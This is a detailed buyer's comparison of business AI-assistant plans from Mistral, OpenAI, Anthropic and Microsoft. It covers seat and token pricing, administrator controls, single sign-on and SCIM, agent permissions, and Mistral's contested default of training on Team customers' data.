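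The comparison is most uncertain at high usage, because neither rival gives a figure for a premium seat's usage limit. If the developers needed twice as many tokens, Vibe with Large 4 would cost $10,131.60, and premium seats would be cheaper, provided their limits still covered the work. Price per token also understates the cost of a model that needs three attempts to fix a problem.

The $40,800 is an extreme case, since a company could use a cheaper Claude model or buy discounted bundles. Still, premium seats are a much better deal than metered Fable usage if they cover the same work. At Fable's price, the extra $80 for a premium seat pays for itself once a developer needs Claude to read about 6.7 million more tokens and write about 0.67 million more in a month. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same API price as Fable, but OpenAI charges for extra usage in ChatGPT Business at separate credit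 rates.

### Claims that Mistral is cheaper

ChatGPT Business costs only a cent more than Vibe Team. TechRadar wrote in July that ChatGPT "costs more at comparable tiers" than Vibe, but that description fits ChatGPT Plus and Vibe Pro better.

*Mistral Vibe 2.0*, by the marketing agency Twaino, describes Mistral's prices as a disruption and compares Team at $24.99 with GitHub Copilot Enterprise at $39. But GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant and its $39 plan is for large organisations, so the two plans differ in both product and level. Twaino also lists another GitHub Copilot plan at $19, which is cheaper than Team. Claude Team would have supported Twaino's argument better, because it cost $5.01 a month more than Vibe Team until Anthropic cut its price in January.

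*Claude vs Mistral AI Pricing (2026)*, from the comparison site CostBench, claims the largest saving: $28,000 a year for a company with 25 seats that chooses Mistral over Claude. It compares Mistral's student plan, at about $6 a month, with Claude Max at $100. A company can't put its staff on a student discount, and Max is an individual plan for heavy users. On annual billing, 25 standard seats cost $3 a year less in total on Vibe Team than on Claude Team.

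Mistral's Team seat isn't meaningfully cheaper than its rivals' seats. Mistral may still cost less overall for a company with a few developers whose extra usage is moderate, if its cheaper models are good enough for their work. A small company could also buy everyone Pro instead of Team. Twenty Pro subscriptions billed annually cost $2,877.60 a year, $1,922.40 less than 20 standard seats from either rival, and most of the published usage limits are the same as on Team. However, Mistral designed Pro for individuals, and the company would have to manage without Team's shared administration.

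## The Enterprise plan and the controls given to administrators

Mistral offers single sign-on only on Enterprise, which has no published price, so a company whose staff must log in through its own identity system can't use Vibe Team. Enterprise also adds audit logs, custom models and private deployment. Everyday management of people and permissions appears to be much the same on both plans.

### Organisation, workspaces and roles

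Administrators manage Vibe from the Admin Panel, which also covers Studio, Mistral's platform for developers who build their own software on its models. Mistral's *Admin overview* calls a customer's company account an organisation. Each organisation contains one or more workspaces, and the people in it are called members.

A workspace is a separate area for a department, product or project. According to Mistral's *Create your first Workspace*, an organisation starts with one and can have up to 500, each with its own members, API keys, connectors and spending limit. Mistral's *Workspaces in Vibe* explains that administrators can switch off any of nine Vibe features in each workspace, including Work Mode, web search and memories. They can also set each workspace to delete chats automatically after 30, 90, 180 or 365 days.

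The separation is inconvenient for someone who works in two departments. Conversations, projects, skills and scheduled tasks stay in the workspace where the user created them, and usually have to be recreated for use in another. But administrators can share document libraries across the organisation, according to Mistral's *Switch Organization or Workspace*.

A company's top administrators always have full access to every workspace. Some Enterprise customers that need stronger separation, perhaps between subsidiaries, have an "Enterprise Account", which links several organisations.

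Roles determine what each person may do. Mistral's *Roles and permissions (RBAC)* lists three organisation-wide roles: Member allows use of the products, Billing covers subscriptions and invoices, and Admin gives full control. Each workspace also has its own roles. For example, a User gets Vibe but not Studio, and a Developer gets the reverse.

By default, Mistral makes every new member of a workspace a Workspace Contributor, who can use all the products, so an accountant who needs only Vibe also gets Studio. To remove the extra access, an administrator has to add the narrower User role and also remove the Contributor role, because a person with several roles has all the permissions of each.

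Administrators can put people in a group and give the whole group a role in a workspace, which in a large company is faster than assigning roles one person at a time. Seats are separate from roles, and administrators can switch a member's Vibe seat on or off in the member list.

### One employee, from joining to leaving

Before connecting Mistral to a company's identity system, an administrator on the Enterprise plan has to prove that the company owns its email domain by adding a short text record to the domain's public settings. Mistral estimates that both steps take 20 minutes, although the record can take up to a day to become visible. If the record later disappears, Mistral emails the administrators and, after ten days, removes the domain and stops the features that depend on it.

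On her first day, Anna enters her work email address on Mistral's login page. The password field disappears, and Mistral sends her to the company's own login page. After she logs in there, Mistral creates her account. She also gets a seat if the administrator has turned on automatic assignment and a seat is free, according to Mistral's *Single sign-on (SSO)*. An administrator can then add her to the finance group, which has access to the finance workspace.

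On the Team plan, an administrator would invite Anna by email. The company could also let anyone with an address on its verified domain join automatically. Unlike single sign-on, this second method only controls who can join, so Anna would still log in to Mistral separately, outside the company's own login rules.

If Anna later moves to the sales department, the administrator changes her group. Her old chats and scheduled tasks stay in the finance workspace.

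When she leaves the company, the administrator has three options, which Mistral calls deactivating, removing and deleting a member. Deactivation is usually the right one for an employee:

- **Sign-in:** Anna is signed out and can't sign in again, in this organisation or any other that she belongs to with the same account.
- **API keys:** Mistral deletes every key she owns, and automations that use those keys stop working.
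- **Seats:** Her seats become free for someone else.
- **Content:** Her conversations, files and agents stay where they are, and Mistral keeps her roles and group memberships in case she returns.

Losing the API keys is the change most likely to cause trouble. If Anna set up a nightly sales report with her own key, the report stops when she leaves. Before then, an administrator can look up her keys in her member profile and move the report to a service account, which is an identity for software. If she is only on long leave, reactivating her restores her roles and groups, and her seat if one is free, but not her keys.

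Removing a user from an organisation ends their access to that organisation only and leaves their Mistral account intact. Mistral recommends removal for outside collaborators, but warns that a removed employee who can still use the company's single sign-on may be able to rejoin. Deletion erases the account permanently, and the company's identity system must request it through SCIM.

When SCIM is on, deactivating an employee in the company's own identity system also deactivates them in Mistral. With single sign-on alone, disabling the employee's company login would stop them from signing in, but probably wouldn't delete their API keys or free their seat. Someone would still have to deactivate them in Mistral's panel. Team customers can also deactivate employees there, provided the employee's email address is on a domain the customer has verified.

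### What administrators can stop an agent from doing

An agent that can send email and edit customer records needs tighter control than a chatbot. Administrators control it mostly through connectors. In each workspace, they can set a connector to Allowed, Restricted or Blocked, according to Mistral's *Connectors*. "Restricted" allows only the functions the administrator selects. When Mistral introduced the controls in June 2026, it gave the example of letting finance use internal data without the open web, while engineers have both the internet and developer tools.

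The connected application's own permissions also apply. If a member can't open a folder in SharePoint, the agent shouldn't be able to open it for them. GitHub and Slack need more care because an administrator can connect them once for the whole organisation, through what Mistral calls "shared bot access", and members can then use them without signing in individually. A member could presumably ask the agent for anything the shared account can access, so it makes sense to give that account as little access as possible.

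A company may not be able to force the agent to ask before it acts, because Mistral's list of workspace settings includes no way to stop users from turning off the approval pause. An administrator worried about unapproved emails can block the agent's email-sending function, but employees then have to send its drafts themselves.

Developers are harder to control centrally because, in Code Mode, they can use both the connectors that administrators have approved and "local MCP servers", links that run on their own machines. Mistral mentions approval only for the connectors. A company that handles sensitive code should ask whether it can block the local servers.

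The audit log alone is probably not enough to trace everything an agent does. Mistral's *Audit logs*, in a copy from 28 July 2026, lists sign-ins, changes to roles and settings, the creation of API keys, and the creation and deletion of conversations. It doesn't list the agent's actions in other applications, so an investigator would probably also need the customer database's log to find out who had the agent delete a customer record. Administrators can also turn on "conversation tracing", which collects technical records of conversations, token use and errors in a workspace.

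### Team and Enterprise compared

The table gives the date of the Mistral page used for each entry. Both plans also let a company opt out of training on its data.

| Control | Team | Enterprise | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain verification | Yes | Yes | 27 November 2026 |
| Data export | Yes | Presumably | 23 October 2026 |
| SAML single sign-on | No | Yes | 19 November 2026 |
| SCIM | No | Private preview | 19 November 2026 |
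| Audit logs | No | Yes | 23 October 2026 |
| Admin API | No | Preview, on request | 24 November 2026 |
| Limits per workspace | No plan restriction stated | Yes, also through the Admin API | July and 24 November 2026 |
| Custom models | No | Yes | 23 October 2026 |
| Private deployment | No | Yes | 23 October 2026 |

Mistral's Admin API lets a company's own software create users, manage workspaces and set spending limits. In July 2026, *Admin overview* listed it as available to both Team and Enterprise customers. By 24 November, Mistral's *Admin API overview* listed it as available only to Enterprise customers who request access, and noted that ordinary API keys don't work with it. The later page is also more specific, so Team customers probably can't use the API.

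SCIM is still unfinished. Mistral described it in July as an upcoming feature, and by 19 November it had reached private preview. A company that depends on SCIM should get a general release date written into its contract, or at least test the preview before signing.

In July, administrators could search the audit log in Mistral's panel but not export it. This limited its use to security teams, which normally collect logs from many systems in one place. The Admin API can now retrieve the logs, which may solve the problem for companies with the staff to connect it to their own systems.

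### Single sign-on in the self-serve plans

Mistral requires an Enterprise contract for single sign-on. OpenAI still included it in ChatGPT Business on 6 December 2026, and Anthropic includes it in Claude Team.

| Plan | Single sign-on | SCIM | Audit log | Spending limits | How to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Team | No | No | No | Per workspace | Online |
| ChatGPT Business | Yes | No | Not listed | Yes | Online, up to 200 seats |
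| Claude Team | Yes | No | No | Organisation and some individual users | Online, 2 to 150 seats |
| Vibe Enterprise | Yes | Private preview | Yes | Per workspace | Sales team |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Per user and group | Sales team or AWS Marketplace |
| Claude Enterprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Organisation, groups and users | Online from 20 seats, sales team from 50 |

A firm of 50 people that requires all software to use the company login would probably choose ChatGPT Business or Claude Team, either of which would cost it $12,000 a year on annual billing. Vibe Team would cost $6 less a year but would not meet the requirement, and the firm would have to negotiate a price with Mistral for Vibe Enterprise.

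All three vendors reserve SCIM for their Enterprise plans, as OpenAI confirms for ChatGPT. It is easiest to get from Anthropic, because a company with at least 20 users can buy Claude Enterprise online with a credit card, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. The plan also has a Compliance API, which gives a company's own tools access to activity logs, chat histories and files. In May, 28 named partners could use the API, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026). Mistral's Admin API has some of the same functions, but it is in preview.

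"Not listed" in the table means OpenAI's plan descriptions don't mention an audit log. A buyer who needs one should ask OpenAI what activity it records and how to retrieve the records.

Vibe Team has a few advantages over ChatGPT Business. It offers data export, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* rules out self-service export, which ChatGPT Enterprise also lacks. Mistral also lets only administrators manage members. In ChatGPT Business, any member can invite others as long as seats are available, and the customer can't turn this off. These controls are useful, but few companies would choose them over single sign-on.

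In early December, OpenAI also added API credits to ChatGPT Business, a benefit Claude Team already included. OpenAI's 6 December price list sets the limit at $500 a month for each workspace.

### How the three vendors price large contracts

Mistral quotes a price for each Enterprise customer. It lists custom models, custom agents and workflows, a version of Vibe under the customer's own brand, service guarantees, dedicated support and private deployment. Private deployment appeals mainly to companies that want control over where their data goes. Customers may therefore buy very different things, so one company's price would be a poor guide for another. A buyer can ask Mistral to quote the seats, the usage and any deployment work separately, which makes the offer easier to compare with Anthropic's.

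Anthropic publishes much more about Claude Enterprise. The seat fee covers only access to the product. Anthropic bills every token on top at its standard API prices, so the plan has no usage limits. The May copy of Anthropic's price page in *Claude Team vs Enterprise* shows the seat at $20 a month, and the software vendor Runbear gave the same figure in autumn 2026.

Anthropic used to charge large customers a flat fee. In April 2026, *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company was replacing its $40 Standard and $200 Premium seats, which included usage, with seats at $10 for business users and $20 for technical staff. Anthropic also ended discounts of 10–15% on API use for larger customers. Existing customers switch when they renew. Anthropic has since replaced the $10 and $20 seats with a single type.

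According to Tarre, customers also had to commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their usage, and pay it even if they used less. The procurement adviser NPI Financial expected the new billing model to raise costs for most organisations and told buyers to challenge the estimates. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes payment for actual use and doesn't mention a commitment. A buyer would need to check the contract for a minimum payment, which would remove much of the benefit of metered usage for a company whose staff use Claude very little.

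Claude Enterprise charges by usage, so someone needs to monitor spending. Companies that buy it online pay for credits in advance, and everyone draws on the same balance. If a few developers use it up, Claude stops for the whole company until someone buys more. Companies that buy through the sales team get a monthly invoice, so nobody is cut off, but the bill has no limit unless an administrator sets one. Administrators can cap spending for the organisation and for each person, and can see how many working days staff have lost to the caps. Since 28 October 2026, they have also been able to give each team a shared budget, as Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced.

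OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* describes two kinds of agreement. In a credit-based agreement, the customer pays for seats with basic access and buys a shared pool of credits for heavier use. Individual users have no cap by default. Spending after the pool runs out is also uncapped by default, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, so an owner who wants a firm budget has to set the limit on that extra spending to zero. In a token-based agreement, OpenAI charges for usage in dollars, much as Anthropic does, and any seat fee depends on the contract.

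OpenAI doesn't publish a seat price for ChatGPT Enterprise. The software vendor Beam reports deals of $50 to $60 per user per month for 150 seats or more, and about $40 for more than 5,000. In *What ChatGPT Enterprise Actually Costs in 2026*, Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software contracts, gives a range of $55 to $65 for 150 to 499 seats and says that OpenAI requires at least 150 seats and a year's payment in advance. Neither is a strong source. Redress Compliance, for example, recommends ChatGPT Go for firms of 10 to 149 people at $35 to $40 a seat, although Go is an $8 plan for individuals. About $60 is a reasonable starting point for a budget, but the 150-seat minimum needs confirmation from OpenAI.

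The size of the discount may depend on the vendor as well as the customer. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both companies give discounts, but Anthropic takes a hard line with customers who have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI has been more flexible. A company that expects its usage to grow should therefore agree on the price of additional tokens before it signs.

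### A worked example with 100 seats

Suppose a company buys 100 Claude Enterprise seats at $20 a month. The seats cost $24,000 a year, before anyone has used Claude.

The rest of the bill depends on how much the staff use Claude. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Runbear. If everyone uses that model, an office worker for whom it reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 a month adds $6 to the monthly bill. A developer for whom it reads 80 million and writes 8 million adds $240.

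The figure for developers is realistic. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that the average cost of Claude Code at large companies had risen from about $6 to $13 a day. That is $260 for a month of 20 working days.

The table compares the metered bill with Anthropic's old Enterprise seats and with Claude Team billed annually. It assumes that developers had Premium seats, office workers had Standard seats, and the usage included with these seats was enough.

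| Staff | Metered usage per year | Claude Enterprise, with seats | Old Enterprise seats | Claude Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 office workers | $7,200 | $31,200 | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| 80 office workers and 20 developers | $63,360 | $87,360 | $86,400 | $43,200 |
| 100 developers | $288,000 | $312,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

Anthropic's change made Claude $16,800 a year cheaper for the company of office workers. The mixed company pays almost the same as before, and the company of developers pays 30% more. Whether NPI Financial's prediction of higher costs for most organisations is right therefore depends on how much staff use agents. The prediction looks more plausible for companies that use the strongest models. The mixed company would pay $277,440 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, which is four times that of Sonnet 5.5.

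Repeated input could lower the bill, because Runbear gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens for text that Sonnet 5.5 has already processed and stored. If four-fifths of the input qualified, the mixed company's total would fall from $87,360 to about $55,260. Administrators can also restrict staff to cheaper models. Anthropic's "Efficient mode", introduced in October, keeps work on the Sonnet and Haiku models, which cost less than Fable.

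Claude Team is the cheapest option in every row, provided its limits are high enough. The company of office workers would pay $7,200 more a year for Enterprise, mainly to get SCIM, audit logs and the Compliance API. The mixed company would pay $44,160 more, so it should first check whether 20 Premium seats would cover its developers' work.

On a token-based agreement, OpenAI charges the same $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol as Anthropic does for Sonnet 5.5, so the mixed company's usage would again cost $63,360, before any discount and the seat fee. On a credit-based agreement at $60 a seat, 100 seats would cost $72,000 a year, plus any credits beyond those in the contract. If OpenAI requires 150 seats, the company would pay $108,000 and leave a third of the seats unused. It would do better to consider ChatGPT Business, which has single sign-on and allows up to 200 people.

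Without a price from Mistral, a buyer cannot compare the plans directly, but can work out the highest quote that would still match Claude Enterprise. Suppose Mistral charged a seat fee and billed all usage at its API prices. The mixed company's tokens would cost $47,520 a year with Mistral Medium 3.5, or about $18,780 with the cheaper Mistral Large 4. Mistral could then charge up to $33 per seat per month with Medium, or $57 with Large, before the total exceeded Claude Enterprise's $87,360. This assumes that Mistral's models use the same number of tokens for the same work, which the company would have to test. It also excludes private deployment, where the customer may have to pay for the computers too.

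Metered billing suits a company with many occasional users, since it pays almost nothing for people who rarely open the product. It also suits a company whose usage varies a lot from month to month, if someone monitors the limits. Flat seats are better for steady, heavy users who stay just within their allowance, and for finance departments that need to know the bill in advance. A shared pool of credits works best for a large company that can predict its total usage and negotiate a discount.

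Vibe Enterprise makes most sense for a company that wants a custom model or a private deployment. Mistral has not finished SCIM, so a company that only needs single sign-on, SCIM and audit logs can get all three sooner from Anthropic, at a published price.

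## Whether Mistral trains on business customers' prompts

Mistral trains its models on Vibe Team customers' conversations unless someone switches this off. Only Enterprise customers start with training off. Until the end of summer 2026, Mistral promised Team customers the same default on its help pages, but at least one company says it learned from its own employees that training was on.

### The default on each plan

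Mistral has one default rule for training on customers' prompts and answers in Vibe and another for Vibe Enterprise, according to its *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, saved on 14 November 2026. Team therefore falls under the general Vibe rule, and Cornelißen (2026) reads it the same way in *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App*.

| Plan | Training at the start | Who can change it |
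|---|---|---|
| Free, Student and Pro | On | The user |
| Team | On | Each user and, according to customers, an administrator for the whole company |
| Enterprise | Off | An administrator |

The training switch for Vibe is in the Admin Panel's privacy settings, and the phone app has its own checkbox, "Enable data sharing". Companies that also build software on Mistral's models have a separate switch for API requests. In November, Mistral told pay-as-you-go API customers that they could opt out of training, but did not say whether it was on by default.

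Mistral can still train on feedback after a customer switches training off. On every plan, including Enterprise, a user who clicks thumbs up or down and adds a comment allows Mistral to train on the rating, the prompt and the answer. Mistral's *Privacy Policy* (2025) defined feedback more broadly, as any rating plus the prompt and answer it refers to, so it is safer to assume a click alone is enough. An employee who marks down a bad summary of a contract could therefore let Mistral train on the contract. One Team customer listed a switch for user feedback among the administrator settings, and a company with confidential documents should probably turn it off.

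Experimental models, which Mistral calls Labs or Preview Models, are another exception, and opting out for other products doesn't cover them. According to *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, customers can keep Labs data out of training by activating zero data retention. In May, Mistral's terms also allowed it to train on conversations flagged by its automated moderation. ConductAtlas' *Default AI Model Training Opt-In* quotes a similar clause from the consumer terms.

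Mistral is less clear about how the default applies to programming. Cornelißen points out that Mistral refers only to Vibe in general and doesn't mention coding sessions. He advises companies to opt out, or ask Mistral, before letting the agent work on their code.

### What Mistral promised before September

When Mistral launched its paid plans in February 2025, it excluded Team data from training by default and let Pro users opt out, according to Data Phoenix's *Mistral revamped its AI assistant Le Chat*. Mistral's privacy policy that November repeated the exclusion for Team customers. By the following summer, Mistral's own pages contained conflicting statements about training on data from both plans.

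| Date | Mistral's page | Pro | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 | Privacy policy | On | Off | Off |
| 11 May 2026 | Commercial Terms | Training allowed unless the customer opts out | Training allowed unless the customer opts out | Not among the plans listed for training |
| 28 May 2026 | Product documentation | Off | Off | Off |
| 14 June and 4 July 2026 | Help page on opting out | On | Off | Off |
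| 6 October and 14 November 2026 | Help page on training | On | On | Off |

The third row comes from Mistral's *Privacy*, saved on the day of the rebrand. A Pro subscriber who relied on it would have seen no need to opt out, but two weeks later would have found the opposite advice in Mistral's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*. The July copy of that help page also warned that uploaded documents count as input and can be used for training, but the documentation had excluded documents stored in Vibe's libraries.

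The contract matters most for Team customers. ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* quotes the May version, which let Mistral train on data from free subscriptions, Le Chat Pro and Le Chat Teams "where Customer has not opted-out of training". This may not contradict the help page, since Mistral could have treated every Team customer as already opted out. But the contract didn't require Mistral to keep doing so, so customers who relied on the help page had weaker protection than it seemed.

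On 27 July, Mistral also removed the sentence in its privacy policy that excluded some paying customers' data from training. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes the sentence as covering Enterprise and paid API use. The November 2025 version had also named Team, so either Mistral had already removed Team or the record left it out. ConductAtlas notes that the new policy doesn't state that Mistral now trains on this data. The policy also doesn't cover personal data that companies process for their business, so the contract matters more to an employer.

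Mistral changed the contract on 5 August. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, it replaced the list of plans with a rule that depends on whether training is on or off by default for each product. Customers now have to look up the default elsewhere, such as in the settings or on the help pages that had contradicted each other.

### The September dispute

Around the start of September, a Team customer complained on a programming forum. Most of what is known about the next few days comes from this customer and the people who replied, because Mistral doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly.

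The customer said it had chosen Mistral because it wanted a European supplier with central privacy controls. It found that Pro trained on prompts by default, so it bought Team instead. Its employees then told management that training was on in their accounts. The administrator could find no company-wide switch and would have had to ask each employee to turn training off, with no way to check that they had.

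According to the customer, Mistral's support staff apologised for updating the documentation late and gave the company credits. They also confirmed that Mistral had removed the company-wide switch from Team earlier in the year but kept it for Enterprise. Some of the company's test prompts had already gone into training data, and Mistral removed them after the complaint.

Another customer, who wasn't on Enterprise, still had the company-wide switch and said training had stayed off since he disabled it when he created his account. The complaining customer suspected that Mistral had removed the switch only from new accounts, which would explain both reports, but neither customer could confirm it.

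About a day after the complaint, the customer reported that the switch was back and that Mistral had added a line to its documentation saying Team administrators could use it. Unlike before, the switch was set to allow training by default, so the company still had to turn it off.

By 2 September, Enterprise DNA's *Mistral starts training on free and paid-consumer input by default* listed Team among the plans whose customers' data Mistral now used for training. The contract didn't change in substance during those days. On 3 September, ConductAtlas detected only a new table of contents and section headings in the August terms.

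A month later, on 6 October, Mistral's help page on training still listed only Enterprise as excluded by default. So did the November copy, so the new default was not a brief documentation error. Belfiore (2026), in *Mistral Vibe et vos données personnelles*, also found that the data rules differed between Vibe, the API and the command-line version.

On 25 September, Mistral made it harder for customers to refuse future changes to the contract. Before then, they could object to a material change within 30 days and stay on the old terms for up to a year. Now, according to ConductAtlas, a customer who disagrees has to stop using the service before the change takes effect. Mistral doesn't refund payments, so a company that had paid for a year of Team would lose the remaining months. The earlier right to object might not have helped in September, because Mistral changed the default without changing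 the contract.

### ChatGPT Business, Claude Team and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike Vibe Team, ChatGPT Business and Claude Team exclude customers' data from training by default. OpenAI doesn't train on business or API customers' data by default, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) by The AI Downside, a critical blog that bases this claim on OpenAI's own documentation. On its price list, Anthropic promises Team customers "no model training on your content by default", which the complaining customer cited as one reason they were disappointed with Mistral.

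In its 2025 documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft promised not to train foundation models on customers' prompts, answers or the company files that Copilot reads. A buyer should confirm that the current terms contain the same promise.

The consumer plans are more alike. OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" or sends OpenAI an opt-out request. In September, some users reported that the setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, although several users in the EU said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) that it uses chats and coding sessions from Claude Free, Pro and Max if the user allows it, with exceptions for conversations flagged for safety review.

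An employer therefore has a reason to keep staff off personal accounts with any of these vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic turn off training by default even on their cheapest business plans, but a company using Mistral has to buy Enterprise or turn training off itself on Team.

### What one forgotten setting can expose

The company-wide switch matters so much because a company that relies on each employee to turn training off will probably miss someone. If each of 50 employees has a 95% chance of turning it off, two or three will leave it on, on average, and the chance that all 50 turn it off is only about 8%. Even if each employee were 99% reliable, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one left it on.

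Uploaded documents count as input, so one employee can expose a lot of information. Someone in finance who wants a summary of a draft acquisition agreement may upload the whole document. Enterprise DNA advises companies to ban the use of sensitive customer data on any plan that trains on input by default.

An agent can also read documents that nobody uploads. In May, Mistral promised not to train on data fetched through connectors. Its July privacy policy dropped that promise and began counting data from connected services as input. The August contract also widened its definition of customer data to include "access to data" and the customer's "coding environment". Mistral may still exclude connector data in practice, but a company should ask Mistral to confirm that in writing. Anthropic excludes raw connector content even on its consumer plans, unless the user copies it into the conversation.

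The chance that a future model would reproduce one particular document is probably small. But the customer would have no good way to check, and it may have promised its own clients not to let a supplier use their documents for other purposes. Training would also be hard to undo. The May contract gave Mistral a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to train on data covered by the exceptions. An opt-out stops future training on the data, but Mistral doesn't promise to undo past training. In its 2025 privacy policy, Mistral warned of "technical limitations" on personal data requests that concern model training.

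Compensation might be small, too. ConductAtlas reports that the August contract no longer exempts breaches of confidentiality from the limit on Mistral's liability. The limit is what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $4,797.60 for a company with 20 Team seats on annual billing. The limit would matter if Mistral trained on a company's data after an opt-out. If nobody had opted out, the contract would probably allow the training, and the company might have no claim.

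### The case for Mistral

Mistral lets customers on every plan, even the free one, opt out of training, and it excludes Enterprise customers by default. A Team administrator who knows about the setting can probably opt the whole company out in a few minutes. No customer in the September discussion showed that Mistral had ignored an opt-out, and the one who had disabled training early said his opt-out had stayed in effect.

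Mistral also has a plausible reason to want the data. It says it uses prompts and feedback to improve its models, and as a smaller company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, it has much to gain from seeing where its agent fails. Customers who don't mind sharing their data may benefit from better models later.

These are good arguments for offering the choice, but weaker ones for training by default in a company plan. Vibe Team costs almost the same as ChatGPT Business or Claude Team, so Mistral offers little discount in exchange for the data. The change was also easy to miss for customers who had reasonably concluded from the earlier help pages that they had nothing to switch off.

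A company that still prefers Vibe Team should turn training off before inviting employees, then check the setting from an ordinary employee's account. It should also check the API and feedback switches, and save a dated copy of the settings in case the default changes again.

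## Microsoft Copilot: competing with the software companies already use

A company that runs on Microsoft 365 keeps its email in Outlook, its files in SharePoint and its employees' accounts in Entra ID. Microsoft can sell that company Copilot as an addition to a subscription it already pays for, and Copilot can search the mail and files without anyone having to connect them. Mistral has to persuade the same company to take on a second supplier and give it access to the data it keeps with Microsoft.

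Until December 2026, companies could buy Copilot only as an add-on to Microsoft 365. A small company needed one of four base plans (Business Basic, Business Standard, Business Premium or Apps for Business), according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Launches Cheaper Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, AI Add-On for Small Organizations*. Microsoft ended that requirement on 1 December (*Expanding the availability of Copilot*, 2026).

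A Microsoft 365 subscription still makes a large difference to what Copilot can do. Customers without one can chat, use versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint within the Copilot app, and link Copilot to Google Drive, Sheets and Calendar through plugins. Only Microsoft 365 customers get Copilot inside their own Outlook, Teams and Office apps. They also get Work IQ, which searches a company's emails, meetings, chats and documents for information relevant to a request. Without Work IQ, Copilot depends on links to other companies' software, much as Vibe does.

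### What Copilot costs

The table gives US prices per user per month, before tax. The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, as KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Business Now Sells Without Microsoft 365* recorded it in December. The fourth comes from Microsoft's version of that page for large customers, and the last from Foley's *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (2026).

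| Plan | With a yearly commitment | Month by month | Date seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Business | $18 in the first year, then $21 | $25.20 | 4 December 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | $23.50 | $28.20 | 4 December 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Premium with Copilot | $32 | $38.40 | 4 December 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, for large customers | $30 | Not listed | 21 November 2026 |
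| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 | Not listed | 9 March 2026 |

Copilot Business is for companies with up to 300 users, and the $18 offer runs until 31 December 2026. Microsoft has closed the old add-on licence to new orders, but existing customers can renew it or change their number of seats, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). The new standalone licences cost the same as the add-ons, at $30 for the large-customer version and $21 for Copilot Business (Muchiri, *Microsoft bietet Copilot jetzt separat an*).

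E7 is a suite for large companies that went on sale on 1 May. It combines the existing E5 suite with Copilot, the Entra Suite for identity and network access, and Agent 365, which administrators use to monitor and manage AI agents. The reseller TrustedTech, in *Microsoft 365 E7 Everything You Need to Know About the Frontier Suite*, says the parts would cost about $117 if bought separately. It also reports that the prices of the older E3 and E5 suites were due to rise by $3 in July, to $39 and $60. At those prices, E5 and Copilot together cost $90, so a company that already wants both can get the rest of E7 for $9 more.

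The prices of the small-business bundles are harder to interpret. In March, *Act Now* (bryallen, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced list prices from 1 July of $35 for Business Standard with Copilot and $43 for Business Premium with Copilot. Temporary offers lowered the prices to $22 and $32 until the end of June. The current prices of $23.50 and $32 are still far below the July list prices and may be another temporary offer.

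A footnote on Microsoft's price page describes a discount that ends on 31 December and applies only to the first year. The bundles' price cuts may be permanent, though, because the page marks only Copilot Business as reduced. The monthly prices also suggest this, since the one for Copilot Business is 20% above the undiscounted $21, while those for the bundles are 20% above the current $23.50 and $32. A buyer should still get the renewal price in writing, because a return to list price would add $11.50 per user per month to Business Standard with Copilot.

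At current prices, buying Copilot Business alone makes little sense for most companies that could use the Office apps. KBY Technologies calculates that Business Standard with Copilot costs only $2.50 more than Copilot Business at its standard price. The difference is $5.50 while Copilot Business is on offer at $18.

In these companies, Vibe also competes with Copilot Chat, which eligible Microsoft 365 plans include at no extra cost. It answers questions using the web and files that the user uploads, and also works in Outlook. Microsoft began limiting heavy use of it in early November, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*. Microsoft doesn't publish the limits, which can vary during the day, and administrators can't see or change them. Even so, employees who only ask occasional questions may not need a paid assistant.

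### What Microsoft charges for agents

A Copilot seat covers what Microsoft calls everyday AI: chat, Copilot in the Office apps, and ready-made agents such as Researcher and Analyst. Microsoft charges by use, in Copilot Credits, for work that the user hands over to an agent. This applies to Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks; Code, which builds applications from plain-language descriptions; Autopilot, a newer agent feature; and the Work IQ APIs, through which other companies' agents can use Work IQ. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) also includes parts of Copilot in SharePoint among the features charged this way.

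Cowork is the nearest equivalent to Vibe's Work Mode. In March, bryallen listed it among the features that Copilot Business included "at no additional cost". It became generally available in June, and by late September Microsoft was charging for it based on usage. LeMagIT's *Microsoft unifie les capacités de Copilot et scinde son modèle tarifaire* (2026) reported the pricing change and said that Microsoft had also brought its agents together in one interface, as Anthropic and Mistral had already done.

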